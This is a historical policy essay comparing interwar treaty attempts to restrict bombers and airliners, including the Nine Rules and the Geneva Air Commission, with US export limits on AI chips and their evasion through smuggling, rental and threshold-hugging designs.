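# What interwar attempts to limit bombers teach about controlling dual-use AI

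## The fear of the bomber and the problem of a technology with two uses

Between 1918 and 1934, governments tried several times to limit bombers by treaty, and some wanted to abolish them. These attempts failed partly for political reasons, since France would not disarm without guarantees of its security and Germany wanted the same rights as everyone else. There was also a technical problem. An aeroplane that carried passengers could also carry bombs, so a country that gave up its air force but kept its airlines could still have attacked a city. Diplomats spent years looking for a rule that would stop airliners from being used as bombers without damaging civil aviation. Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence, since a model that writes and repairs software can also help someone break into it.

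### The bomber and the "knock-out blow"

Interwar bombers were aeroplanes that carried bombs to targets on the battlefield or far behind it. Technical experts at Geneva described the aircraft of 1932 in a report printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume I* (1932). Military aircraft had crews of one to five, and a long flight over foreign territory took at least three. To attack a military airfield, an aircraft needed 20 to 40 bombs of 50 to 100 kilograms each and enough fuel to fly 1,200 to 1,500 kilometres. This required a useful load of at least three tons. Useful load is everything an aircraft can carry beyond its empty weight, including passengers, fuel and bombs. Some aircraft could already carry far more. The heaviest military aircraft had a useful load of about 15,000 kilograms, and the heaviest civil aircraft had the largest of all, about 27,000.

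Bombing was inaccurate, and the experts accepted that a crew could not expect to hit a small target with a single bomb, however powerful, and had to drop a whole salvo. A city was a much easier target because precision mattered less. The experts thought that even weak aircraft, in large numbers, could be very effective against a population through their effect on morale, if not through physical damage. Incendiary bombs and gas worried them most, because a small weight of either could do great harm.

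The theory of the "knock-out blow" grew from expectations like these. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) traces its history. The aviation pioneer Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper set it out in 1916, and Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, a former British representative on aviation questions at Geneva, popularised it in a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922. Its proponents reasoned from the stalemate on the Western Front that aeroplanes could fly over the deadlocked armies and bomb the civilians behind them. The civilians' morale would break, and they would force their government to surrender. Groves expected each side to strike at once at the other's dockyards, arsenals and great cities, with thousands of bombers carrying explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. People who accepted the theory thought Britain might collapse within days or weeks, with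 civilian casualties perhaps in the millions.

The evidence for this was thin. Enemy aircraft had raided Britain widely but not heavily during the First World War, and Groves himself wrote that those raids were no guide to what was coming. The theory therefore rested on extrapolation from a technology that was improving fast. A minister in 1932 could not have known that bombing in the Second World War would kill civilians on an enormous scale without making Britain or Germany collapse in the way the theorists had expected, or that radar and faster fighters would make the bomber's journey far more dangerous.

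Groves also saw early on that airlines had military value. He wanted the British government to subsidise civil aviation in peacetime so that it could form the basis of a huge bomber fleet in war, which he thought better than an expensive expansion of the Royal Air Force. According to Holman, he also noted that Britain's airlines were few and weak compared with their Continental rivals. If every nation disbanded its air force, the country with the most airliners could still deliver a knock-out blow by using them as makeshift bombers.

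### Baldwin's speech of 10 November 1932

Stanley Baldwin made the best-known statement of the fear in a House of Commons debate on the eve of Armistice Day. He was not prime minister at the time (Holman, Airminded, 2007) but Lord President of the Council, a Cabinet post with no major duties. He also led the Conservative Party, which held by far the most seats in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition government. He spoke last in the debate, on a Labour motion calling for an immediate and universal reduction of armaments. The House rejected the motion by 402 votes to 44.

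According to Hansard, Baldwin told Parliament that an enemy could bomb any town within reach of an aerodrome in the first five minutes of a war. He said nothing could protect the man in the street, because "the bomber will always get through". He reasoned that bombers would arrive at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of one large town would have to search sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles, possibly full of cloud, for a few aeroplanes. He did not believe that any air force could do it. The only defence, he said, was to attack, which meant having to "kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy".

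In a less often quoted part of the speech, Baldwin discussed what governments might do and was scathing about the ideas then under discussion in Geneva. If a treaty made aeroplanes smaller, he said, scientists would work on a powerful bomb the size of a walnut. If it prohibited bombing, the promise would not last, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Baldwin would have liked nations to abolish their air forces altogether, but he warned that airlines would remain and that "in civil aviation there are the potential bombers".

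He therefore proposed that the countries with air forces, together with Germany, which officially had none, find out whether they could control civil aviation well enough to make disarmament feasible. He expected the inquiry to take a long time, and said of the phrase "international control" that "nobody knows quite what it means". A week later, on 17 November, the British government proposed examining the question at Geneva, on the condition that control must not prevent or hamper the fullest development of aviation. Baldwin repeated that condition in the Commons the following March (Hansard, 1933).

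The speech is better evidence of what a senior politician believed than of what moved the public. In Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), Holman searched the British Newspaper Archive and found that the 1930s press did not quote the famous phrase widely. Only a handful of the reports in late 1932 included it.

### The negotiations, 1919 to 1933

Baldwin spoke nine months into a disarmament conference. The League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the war to keep the peace, had spent more than six years preparing for it.

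| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1919 | The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force. In the Covenant of the League, which formed part of the treaty, member states accepted that peace required them to reduce their own armaments. |
| November 1921 to February 1922 | At the Washington Conference, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. Their experts on aircraft found no practicable way to limit aeroplanes. |
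| May 1926 to December 1930 | The Preparatory Commission drafted a disarmament treaty. |
| 2 February 1932 | The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva. |
| 17 March 1933 | The conference's Air Commission met for the last time. |
| October 1933 | Germany, under Adolf Hitler since January, left the conference and announced that it was leaving the League. |

The conference continued until November 1934, but the talks on aircraft never revived. In April 1936 Philip Sassoon, a junior air minister, told the Commons that the Air Secretary saw no chance of progress on supervising civil aviation (Hansard, 1936).

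The Preparatory Commission was a fairly small body. According to its own report in the League of Nations documents, it brought together the states on the League's Council and other invited governments, including Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union. By its final session, 27 countries were taking part. A sub-commission of experts from the member governments studied military, naval and air questions. The commission held six sessions, the last interrupted by an eighteen-month break, and produced a draft treaty that left most of the permitted numbers blank. By then, Germany's representative had dissociated himself from the majority's programme.

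The conference was much larger. Delegations from more than 60 nations attended the opening, according to *World Disarmament*, a press cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. Its main negotiating body was the General Commission, on which every delegation could sit. It passed technical questions to commissions for land, naval and air weapons. Every delegation could join these too, and experts and advisers could attend.

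In April 1932 the General Commission asked the Air Commission, the technical committee on aircraft, which air weapons were the most offensive, the most effective against a country's defences and the most threatening to civilians. The purpose was qualitative limitation, which restricts the kinds of weapon allowed rather than their number. The Air Commission answered in June that the danger of an aircraft depended on its useful load and its ability to reach its target, which left open how a treaty should measure either. Governments did not send neutral technicians. Anthony Eden told the Commons that Britain's representative on the air committee was the Secretary of State for Air, the minister responsible for the Royal Air Force (Hansard, 1932).

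### Why a limit on bombers had to reach airliners

The League's Council had raised the difficulty from the beginning. Its questions for the Preparatory Commission, reprinted among the League of Nations papers, included whether there was "any device" for telling civil from military aircraft. If there was none, the commission was to work out how to count civil aircraft when estimating a country's air strength. It was also to consider whether the answer could extend to parts and engines.

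The French delegation stated the problem most fully on 14 April 1932, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). The French wrote that both the Preparatory Commission and the Air Commission had agreed that any limit on air forces was "conditional on the measures which may be taken" to keep countries from using civil aviation for war. Their reason was that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. A government that accepted a limit on its warplanes would then have to fear the growth of its neighbour's airlines. Without some control over those airlines, air forces had to keep competing in numbers and power to avoid falling behind civil progress.

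The French thought that the condition applied even more strongly to abolition. A civil fleet matters more as countries give up more of their bombers. If two neighbours have 1,000 bombers each and one also owns 50 large airliners, the airliners hardly affect the balance. But if both countries scrap all their bombers, those airliners become the only aircraft on either side that can carry a heavy load of bombs to a city.

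Yet according to the same memorandum, a treaty must not obstruct a peaceful means of transport that might be of great service to civilisation. The French believed they could achieve both aims through internationalisation, meaning that international bodies would own the larger transport aircraft.

France had an interest in presenting the link between bombers and airliners as settled, because its plan depended on that link. The Air Commission's report in June was more guarded, and conceded only that civil aircraft could serve military ends "in varying degrees" if a state took them into its armed forces. But Baldwin, who had no stake in the French plan, reached the same conclusion as France in November. Negotiators could dispute how well an airliner would work as a bomber, but few could safely assume that it would not work at all.

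### The same difficulty with AI

Aviation is what policy writers now call a dual-use technology, meaning one that serves both civilian and military purposes or, more broadly, both peaceful and harmful ones. Much of current AI is also dual-use because the leading systems are general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, including ones their developers did not plan for. Some are open-weight models, which anyone can run and alter on their own hardware after downloading the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Training and running a model takes compute, a word that refers both to the computing work AI chips do, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and to the stock of chips that does it.

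A general-purpose model raises the airliner problem because the same skill often makes it both useful and dangerous. A model that can find mistakes in a large program, for example, can help a software firm find and repair a security flaw before anyone exploits it. An intruder with a copy of the program can use the model to find that flaw first and break in. Both uses depend on the same ability, so a regulator could not remove it to stop the intruder without also depriving the firm. A developer can train the model to refuse requests that look like attacks, but a request to find flaws often reads the same whoever makes it.

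The French argument about airliners also applies to a treaty on military AI. Governments that agreed to give up models built for attack would still have to worry about the civilian models and data centres in each other's territory, and the stricter the agreement, the more they would worry. The same chips can serve a bank's customers during the day and run an intelligence service's software at night. Developers also cannot recall copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. A government could try to close the gap by limiting the most capable models and the largest stocks of compute, whoever owns them, but that limit would also apply to hospitals, laboratories and software firms that have no interest in attacking anyone.

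## Performance limits imposed on German aircraft, and on exported AI chips

One way to keep a civilian technology from being used as a weapon is to ban its highest-performing versions. A government sets limits on measurable features, such as speed or carrying capacity, and treats anything above them as military, regardless of how it is used. The Allies imposed such limits on German aircraft in 1922, and the United States has imposed them on AI chips sold to China since October 2022. In both cases a stronger power set the limits for another country, which is easier than finding limits that every country would accept.

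### Versailles and the ban on building aircraft

Articles 198 to 202 of the Treaty of Versailles dealt with German aviation. Article 198 forbade Germany to have military or naval air forces, and Article 199 required it to discharge their personnel within two months. Article 200 let Allied aircraft fly over Germany and land there until the occupying troops had left. Article 201 banned the manufacture and import of aircraft, engines and parts for six months. Under Article 202, Germany had to hand over its military and naval aircraft and equipment.

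These articles did not define a military aircraft. The ban on building aircraft did not need a definition because it covered all of them, but it was due to end on 10 July 1920, six months after the treaty came into force. Germany could then build civil aircraft, and somebody would have to decide which aircraft were civil.

*Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of the German aircraft register, recounts how the Allies put off that decision by extending the ban. In January 1921 they sent Germany six demands on aviation, including that it accept the longer ban and whatever definition of a military aircraft they might later write. Germany refused, arguing that the treaty did not support the demands. In a dispute that also concerned reparations, the Allies occupied three towns in the Rhineland, and on 5 May they threatened to take the whole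 Ruhr. Germany gave way, and on 29 June it passed a law that banned building or importing aircraft indefinitely. Junkers, a leading maker of all-metal aeroplanes, turned to making motorboats, suitcases and cutlery.

An Inter-Allied Aeronautical Commission of Control supervised all this from inside Germany. The US State Department's annotated text of the relevant articles, *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, sets out the commission's powers. Germany paid the costs of the inspectors, who could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked, visit every aircraft factory, aerodrome and shed, and demand lists of personnel, aircraft and orders.

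Even with these powers, the inspectors struggled to tell civil aircraft from military ones. According to Vocke, 122 of the 135 civil aircraft they had approved by 31 March 1921 were former warplanes. Some owners used the permits as cover. They cut the approval stamps out of crashed aircraft and built them into better ones of the same type, put false numbers on engines, and hid spare engines behind false walls. At some airfields, the approved aircraft stood outside while newer ones were kept in the next building. The commission responded harshly. In February 1921 it ordered the destruction of four aircraft that it had cleared the previous August, all belonging to Balug, a small airline in Baden. Vocke describes a vicious circle in which Allied pressure stiffened German resistance and German evasion delayed the end of the ban.

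In February 1922 the commission counted 190 aircraft that German firms had built, or were still building, in breach of the ban. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, small all-metal airliners. The manufacturers replied that the Allies had already cleared these types as civil. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the Allies would take a quarter of the aircraft and the rest would stay under seizure until the ban ended. This proved difficult because many of the F 13s had already left the country, some for the United States and Colombia.

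The clearance of the F 13 was questionable. According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site and not a strong source, the commission decided in February 1920 that the aircraft was a transport with no military use. Within two years Russian and Japanese crews were flying F 13s with bomb racks and machine guns.

### The Nine Rules

The Allies finally issued their definition on 14 April 1922 and lifted the ban on 5 May. Writers in English usually call the definition the Nine Rules. Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, summarised it in a statement that a New Zealand newspaper carried that July, preserved as Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*. An aeroplane counted as military, and was therefore illegal, if it exceeded any of these limits:

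| Characteristic | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | 4,000 metres |
| Speed | 170 kilometres an hour |
| Cargo | 600 kilograms |
| Fuel | A prescribed maximum, which restricted range |

The rules also banned aeroplanes that could fly without a pilot or were suited to military fittings. They limited rigid airships to 30,000 cubic metres and set lower limits for other kinds. Germany had to register its aviation factories, aircraft and pilots, and could keep only as many spare engines and parts as its civil aircraft needed.

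The limit on engine power mattered most. Vocke describes the rules as above all a drastic cap on power, which resulted in low speed, slow climb, a low ceiling and small loads. An early press account of the terms, the Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922), listed power alongside weight, dimensions and speed.

An aeroplane within these limits would have made a poor bomber by the standards of ten years later. It could have carried 600 kilograms, enough for six 100-kilogram bombs or twelve 50-kilogram ones, but the experts at Geneva thought that an attack on an airfield took 20 to 40 bombs. Baldwin expected bombers to arrive at 20,000 feet (about 6,100 metres), higher than the limits allowed. The aeroplane could still have served as a small airliner, with room for perhaps seven passengers and their luggage.

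The rules limited the performance of each aircraft but not the number of aircraft. Eynac believed that Germany could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. If each carried 600 kilograms, 5,000 of them could have lifted 3,000 tonnes in a single flight.

The Aeronautical Committee of Guarantee, a smaller body led by the British Group Captain Arthur Burdett, replaced the control commission. German firms had to send the committee a description of each new aircraft before building it. Vocke found that the firms submitted many designs as a precaution, so that they could choose between approved versions later, and never built a good number of them.

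The Allies also applied the rules to existing aircraft. In November 1922 they had several wartime machines destroyed, although these were long obsolete as weapons. The most important loss was the Staaken E.4/20, an all-metal, four-engine airliner that Adolf Rohrbach had designed and the Zeppelin works had finished in September 1920. It carried 12 to 18 passengers at more than 200 kilometres an hour, nearly as fast as the best fighters of the time. Its builders had to scrap it. The Allies had good reason to see it as a possible bomber, but it was also one of the most advanced passenger aircraft in the world.

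### Factories abroad

The German government responded by paying its aircraft firms to open factories in other countries. Albatros built in Memel, Heinkel in Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, Rohrbach in Denmark, and Junkers in Russia and Sweden. The limits applied only on German soil, so a firm could escape them by moving production to a nearby country.

Junkers went furthest. The Deutsches Museum's *FA 043 Junkers-Werke Teilbestand Luftfahrt und Verwertung (Juluft)* (2023), the guide to the company's archive, records that Junkers opened a factory at Fili, near Moscow, in 1922, at the German government's request, to build military aircraft. The company's works at Limhamn in southern Sweden built the large multi-engined types that Germany could not build at home until 1926. These included three-engined airliners for nine passengers and a three-engined bomber, the K 30. All-Aero's *Flygindustri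 AB* (2025) dates the K 30 to 1924 and reports that it went to Russia.

In 1923 workers at Limhamn also converted a civil mail and freight aircraft, the Junkers A 20, into an armed scout called the R 02. The Junkers history website gives the R 02 a top speed of 170 kilometres an hour, which was also the limit in the Nine Rules. That may be a coincidence, but a company that wanted approval in Germany had good reason to design aircraft that reached the limit without exceeding it.

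Rohrbach kept his design office in Berlin and manufactured in Copenhagen. His Danish company developed three flying boats and then formed a partnership with William Beardmore, a Scottish engineering and shipbuilding firm, as Jason Ford recounts in *The Engineer*. Britain had helped write the rule that the Danish company existed to get round.

Other firms only had to change the paperwork. Danzig, a free city on the Baltic under League of Nations protection, had no ban on importing aircraft. In February 1921 eleven F 13s moved to a new airline there, and painters altered their German registrations by adding a small "z" after the "D", so that D-152 became Dz 152. At least four also kept their German registrations until August.

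The French knew that Germans were building aircraft abroad. Eynac admitted that German construction in Holland, Switzerland and Spain was "a delicate point", but replied that the treaty forbade Germany to import or export military aircraft. That ban did not cover aircraft that a Swedish subsidiary built in Sweden and sold to Russia. In March 1923, according to a cable in the Papers Past archive, French newspapers described a German-run aircraft factory in Russia with 1,000 workers as a most serious menace.

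### What the rules did to German aviation

Vocke believes that the Nine Rules held back German powered flight, and the scrapping of the E.4/20 supports his view. But German aircraft production rose from 47 in 1922 to 406 in 1925, while the rules were still in force, according to a count reproduced in Nagamine (永岑, 2016) that includes Limhamn but leaves out Fili. The same tables list 343 military aircraft between 1920 and 1932, of which 71 were bombers or torpedo aircraft.

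Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The economy recovered after the currency collapsed in 1923, so output would probably have risen in 1924 and 1925 under almost any rules. Aviation historians at ADL, a German research group, attribute much of the 1925 upswing to the better economy. They also describe a boom in motor gliders and light aircraft, which the limits hardly affected. The rules kept large airliners out of German factories for four years, but German engineers could still learn to build them in Malmö or Copenhagen. In 1927 Junkers's Swedish works flew the K 37, a light bomber that Japanese companies developed into an aircraft they built in large numbers.

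### The Paris agreement of 1926

The rules also strained relations with Germany, where politicians saw them as commercial sabotage. In July 1925, when the Allies issued a new set of restrictions, Berlin newspapers published a statement attributed to Chancellor Hans Luther. According to the Northern Advocate's *German Aeronautics* (1925), he held that the restrictions had nothing to do with military questions, that they served only to throttle German competition, and that the Treaty of Versailles did not authorise them.

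Germany could retaliate because it lay in the middle of Europe. It closed its frontier to French aeroplanes and confiscated any that came down there. Time described the result as an imaginary wall that forced air traffic between northern and southern Europe to detour through the Netherlands. France's policy therefore also hurt its own airlines, which needed to cross Germany to reach the east.

In May 1926 Germany reached an agreement in Paris with Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. Germany repeated its promise to have no air force. In return, the Allies let it repeal the aircraft-building restrictions of 1921 to 1923. They also withdrew the Committee of Guarantee, which stopped work in August. German airlines could now fly aircraft of any size.

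Under the new rules, Germany banned aircraft with armour, guns, bombs or bombsights, or with fittings to take them. Anyone who broke the ban faced a fine of up to 10,000 marks and three months in prison. Pilotless aircraft remained illegal. Aircraft with "the technical characteristics of modern fighting aeroplanes" needed a special licence, which the German Ministry of Transport could give only for international races and record attempts. The agreement named the characteristics, including speed, rate of climb and ceiling, but gave no figures for them. This had the advantage over the Nine Rules that the standard would rise as fighters improved, but it left a German ministry to judge what counted as a fighter.

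The agreement also restricted subsidies and capped the number of soldiers who could hold a pilot's licence, but the German army evaded the cap by training pilots in secret. The agreement did not limit the load or range of transport aircraft. After 1926 the only legal difference between a large German airliner and a bomber was equipment that mechanics could install later.

### Engines "for commercial purposes"

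Even a well-drafted limit on aircraft could leave their parts uncontrolled. In the spring of 1934, Time reported that Britain had sold Germany 80 Armstrong Siddeley aeroplane engines. It also reported a rumour that Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's commissioner for disarmament, was in London to arrange the purchase of 150 more, supposedly for commercial purposes. When the French embassy suggested that such powerful engines could easily go into bombers, the British government replied curtly. British law required a licence for exporting war supplies, but an aero engine on its own was hard to class as a war supply because the same engine could power an airliner or a bomber.

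Allied inspectors had met this problem in German arms factories after the war. They had instructions to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery made specially for war material, but many machines could do both kinds of work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, describes this difficulty, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster.

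Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies by distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Their main study leaves out components, because an engine or a chip is not a weapon in itself, but they roughly rate both internal combustion engines and semiconductors as low in distinguishability and high in integration. An AI chip is therefore closer to the Armstrong Siddeley engine than to the bomber. Vaynman and Volpe also warn against blaming technology alone for the lack of treaties on such items, since states have gained little from restraining each other in these areas.

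### The American limits of 2022 and 2023

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first performance limits on AI chips in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it met or exceeded both of two thresholds. One was a computing speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. This second speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results.

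Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded within weeks. Its A100 scored 4,992 on computing speed, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the link to 400, left the computing speed unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later did the same with its more powerful H100, which became the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

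In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the link-speed test. It now calls the computing score total processing performance, or TPP. Data-centre chips needed a licence or prior notice if their TPP was at least 2,400 and their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 1.6. Denser chips could be covered with a TPP as low as 1,600. The density test was meant to stop companies from dividing one powerful chip into several smaller ones that would each pass.

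Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free of the limits until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free of the limits until October 2023 |
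| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Just below the limits of October 2023 |

The H20 had the full link speed again, because the new rule no longer limited it. Its memory was also faster than the H100's. When a model writes an answer, memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does, so the H20 was much better at running models than its TPP suggests. German firms had also tried to work around their limits, by filing spare designs with Burdett's committee. But the Allies were restricting a defeated rival's factories, whereas the American government was acting against the commercial interest of its own exporter, which knew the rule as well as the regulator did.

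A limit on each chip, like the 600-kilogram limit on each aeroplane, does not limit the total. Seven H20s together have more theoretical computing speed than one H100, although they cost more to buy and power, and coordinating them wastes some of that speed.

The US government has changed its limits on chip exports for non-military reasons. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a chip far above the 2023 limits, if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

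### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Some chips reached China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, much as German firms put false numbers on aero engines. The total may be much larger. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. The estimate relies on one firm's own data, and smuggling is hard to measure, so it indicates only the possible scale.

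Enforcement has had gaps as well. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever it was. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms might have been able to buy chips without licences for the previous 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. In November House Democrats asked for records of an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

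Chinese companies could also lawfully rent time in another country on advanced Nvidia chips they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In the 1920s, Junkers could move its production abroad because a metal aeroplane needed little more than a hall, a supply of metal and skilled workers. Only a few plants in the world can make leading AI chips, and no company can set one up in a neighbouring country within a year. Chinese companies instead moved their computing abroad, which took only a contract and a network connection.

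The Bureau tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (roughly 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators must add up the computing in data centres that work as a single system, so they cannot avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

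The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a risk of diversion, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. It is better designed than the 2022 limits in one respect, because it counts the total computing a customer can use as well as the power of each chip. The Nine Rules had no equivalent to this total. The rule's weak point is its reliance on "knowledge", because a cloud company has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, and ownership is harder to check than the speed of a chip.

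### Whether the chip limits bind

The leaks do not show that the limits have failed, because companies would have little reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they could easily buy equivalent ones at home. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, and thinks Chinese developers may now train models at home and run them overseas. These delays and cancellations are an early sign that the rule is changing behaviour, though customers may replace some of the business with smaller contracts below the threshold.

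The limits probably make large-scale computing in China scarcer and more expensive, which delays Chinese developers without stopping them. The Nine Rules had much the same effect on German builders of large aircraft. But the United States has less direct control than the Allies had. Burdett's committee could inspect a German factory, and the Allies could have an airliner broken up, whereas American officials cannot inspect a data centre in Shanghai. Once a chip is there, they can only refuse to supply more.

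One-sided limits also give the restricted country a reason to respond. Germany closed its frontier, and resentment of the air rules fed its wider claim to equal treatment. China never agreed to the American limits, so it breaks no promise by developing its own chips, and it has started to write its own export controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it partly wanted to prevent misuse, so the draft is not simply retaliation.

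The Chinese draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The American rule of November 2026 also eased controls on models, though it tightened the limits on chips. It removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 for model weights (the trained parameters).

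## Weight, horsepower and wing area as tests of a bomber

A general disarmament treaty, unlike the Nine Rules, needed a limit that dozens of governments would accept for their own air forces, and inspectors had to be able to measure it. A bomber's danger lay mainly in the load it could carry to a target. But nobody could determine that load by inspecting a parked aeroplane, because it depended on the engine, the wing, the length of the runway and how much risk the pilot would take.

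Negotiators therefore looked for a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to rise with the danger. Some governments now use training compute this way for AI models. Between 1921 and 1933, negotiators considered horsepower, weight and wing area. They agreed that weight mattered, but not on whether it was enough by itself or where to set the limit.

### Why battleships were easier to limit

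The Washington Conference of 1921 and 1922 set precise limits on battleships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), by New Zealand's delegate, lists by name and tonnage the 70 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that the five main naval powers could keep. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Limiting tonnage worked because everyone knew which ships were battleships, and because a shipyard needed years to build one and could hardly hide it.

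The conference's aircraft experts had no such success. The Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), a press telegram, reported that they could not recommend how many military aeroplanes each country should have, because nobody could limit the number of aeroplanes in peacetime that were easy to convert for war. The magazine Aviation (1922) printed their report under a title that covered the "Numbers, Character and Use" of aircraft. The experts made an exception for airships, which were few and enormous, and left rules on use to a later conference.

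In his introduction to Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a study of attempts to regulate bombing, US Navy captain J.O. Fisher suggested why ships and aircraft differed. Navies had become distinct from merchant fleets only recently, he wrote, as they developed highly specialised warships. Aircraft had not yet specialised as much. Several early airliners were wartime bombers with new fuselages, and in 1921 a designer could still reasonably offer one aeroplane as both a bomber and an airliner.

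The conference limited the tonnage of aircraft carriers but put no limit on aircraft. The British Empire and the United States could each have 135,000 tons of carriers, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. Salmond regretted the lack of a limit on aircraft and thought it a weakness in the naval agreement too, because governments had restricted the battleship while leaving the most formidable threat to it free to develop.

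### Numbers and horsepower in the 1930 draft

The Preparatory Commission returned to the problem in the later 1920s, beginning with limits on the size of air forces as a whole. In April 1927 it looked favourably on a Swedish proposal to cap both the number of aeroplanes and their combined horsepower. The Southland Times' *Disarmament* (1927) explained that the Swedes wanted both caps because a limit on numbers alone would encourage countries to build large bombers, while a limit on horsepower alone would encourage them to build many small aeroplanes.

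If a treaty limited a country only to 100 aeroplanes, the country could build 100 bombers of 2,000 horsepower each. If the treaty instead limited only total horsepower, to 50,000, the country could build 500 light aircraft of 100 horsepower each. With both limits, it could build 100 aeroplanes averaging 500 horsepower, or 25 of the 2,000-horsepower bombers, but not 100 of those bombers or 500 light aircraft. The commission thought governments should commit themselves for only five years because aviation was changing so quickly.

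The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) adopted the Swedish approach. Article 25 limited the number and total horsepower of aeroplanes "capable of use in war" that a country's armed forces had in service or in immediate reserve. It set a separate limit for police and other bodies with military organisation. Article 26 did the same for airships and also limited their total volume. The tables for the permitted figures listed countries only as A, B, C and D and contained no numbers.

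Article 27 was supposed to explain how to measure horsepower, but it had the words "the following rules" with no rules after them. It then required governments to state the volume of airships in cubic metres. The naval chapter of the same draft was far more complete. It defined a ship's standard displacement, including whether to count drinking water, and set maximum tonnages and gun sizes, mostly taken from existing treaties.

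Even with the blanks filled in, Articles 25 and 26 would not have set a maximum for any single aeroplane. A country willing to keep fewer machines could have put its whole allowance into heavy bombers. Airliners would have counted only if they belonged to the armed forces. The draft set quantitative limits, but by the time the full conference opened in 1932, many delegations wanted a qualitative limit that would remove bombers altogether.

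### The Air Commission's answer

The Air Commission's report of 8 June 1932 opened by concluding that all air armaments could serve offensive purposes "to some extent", whatever their defensive uses. Italy, Turkey and the Soviet Union objected to the mention of defence, which the commission had not been asked about, but the commission had voted 18 to 12 to keep it.

Germany proposed a simpler answer, which was to place all military aviation in all three of the General Commission's categories (offensive, effective against defences and threatening to civilians). Its proposal defined an aircraft as military if it had military markings or fittings for weapons, if a factory had made it for the armed forces, if a military crew flew it under orders, or if an armed force owned or requisitioned it. None of these tests involved performance, so an airliner of any size would have remained civil until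 someone armed it, marked it or took it over.

The commission rejected the proposal by 22 votes to 7. Austria, Bulgaria, China, Hungary, Turkey and the Soviet Union voted with Germany. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the debate was heated, and the German delegate argued that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished his country's military aviation because it was aggressive. This was awkward for the British and French, who had helped write the treaty. But Germany also stood to gain, because it had no official air force to give up and its national airline was one of the largest in Europe.

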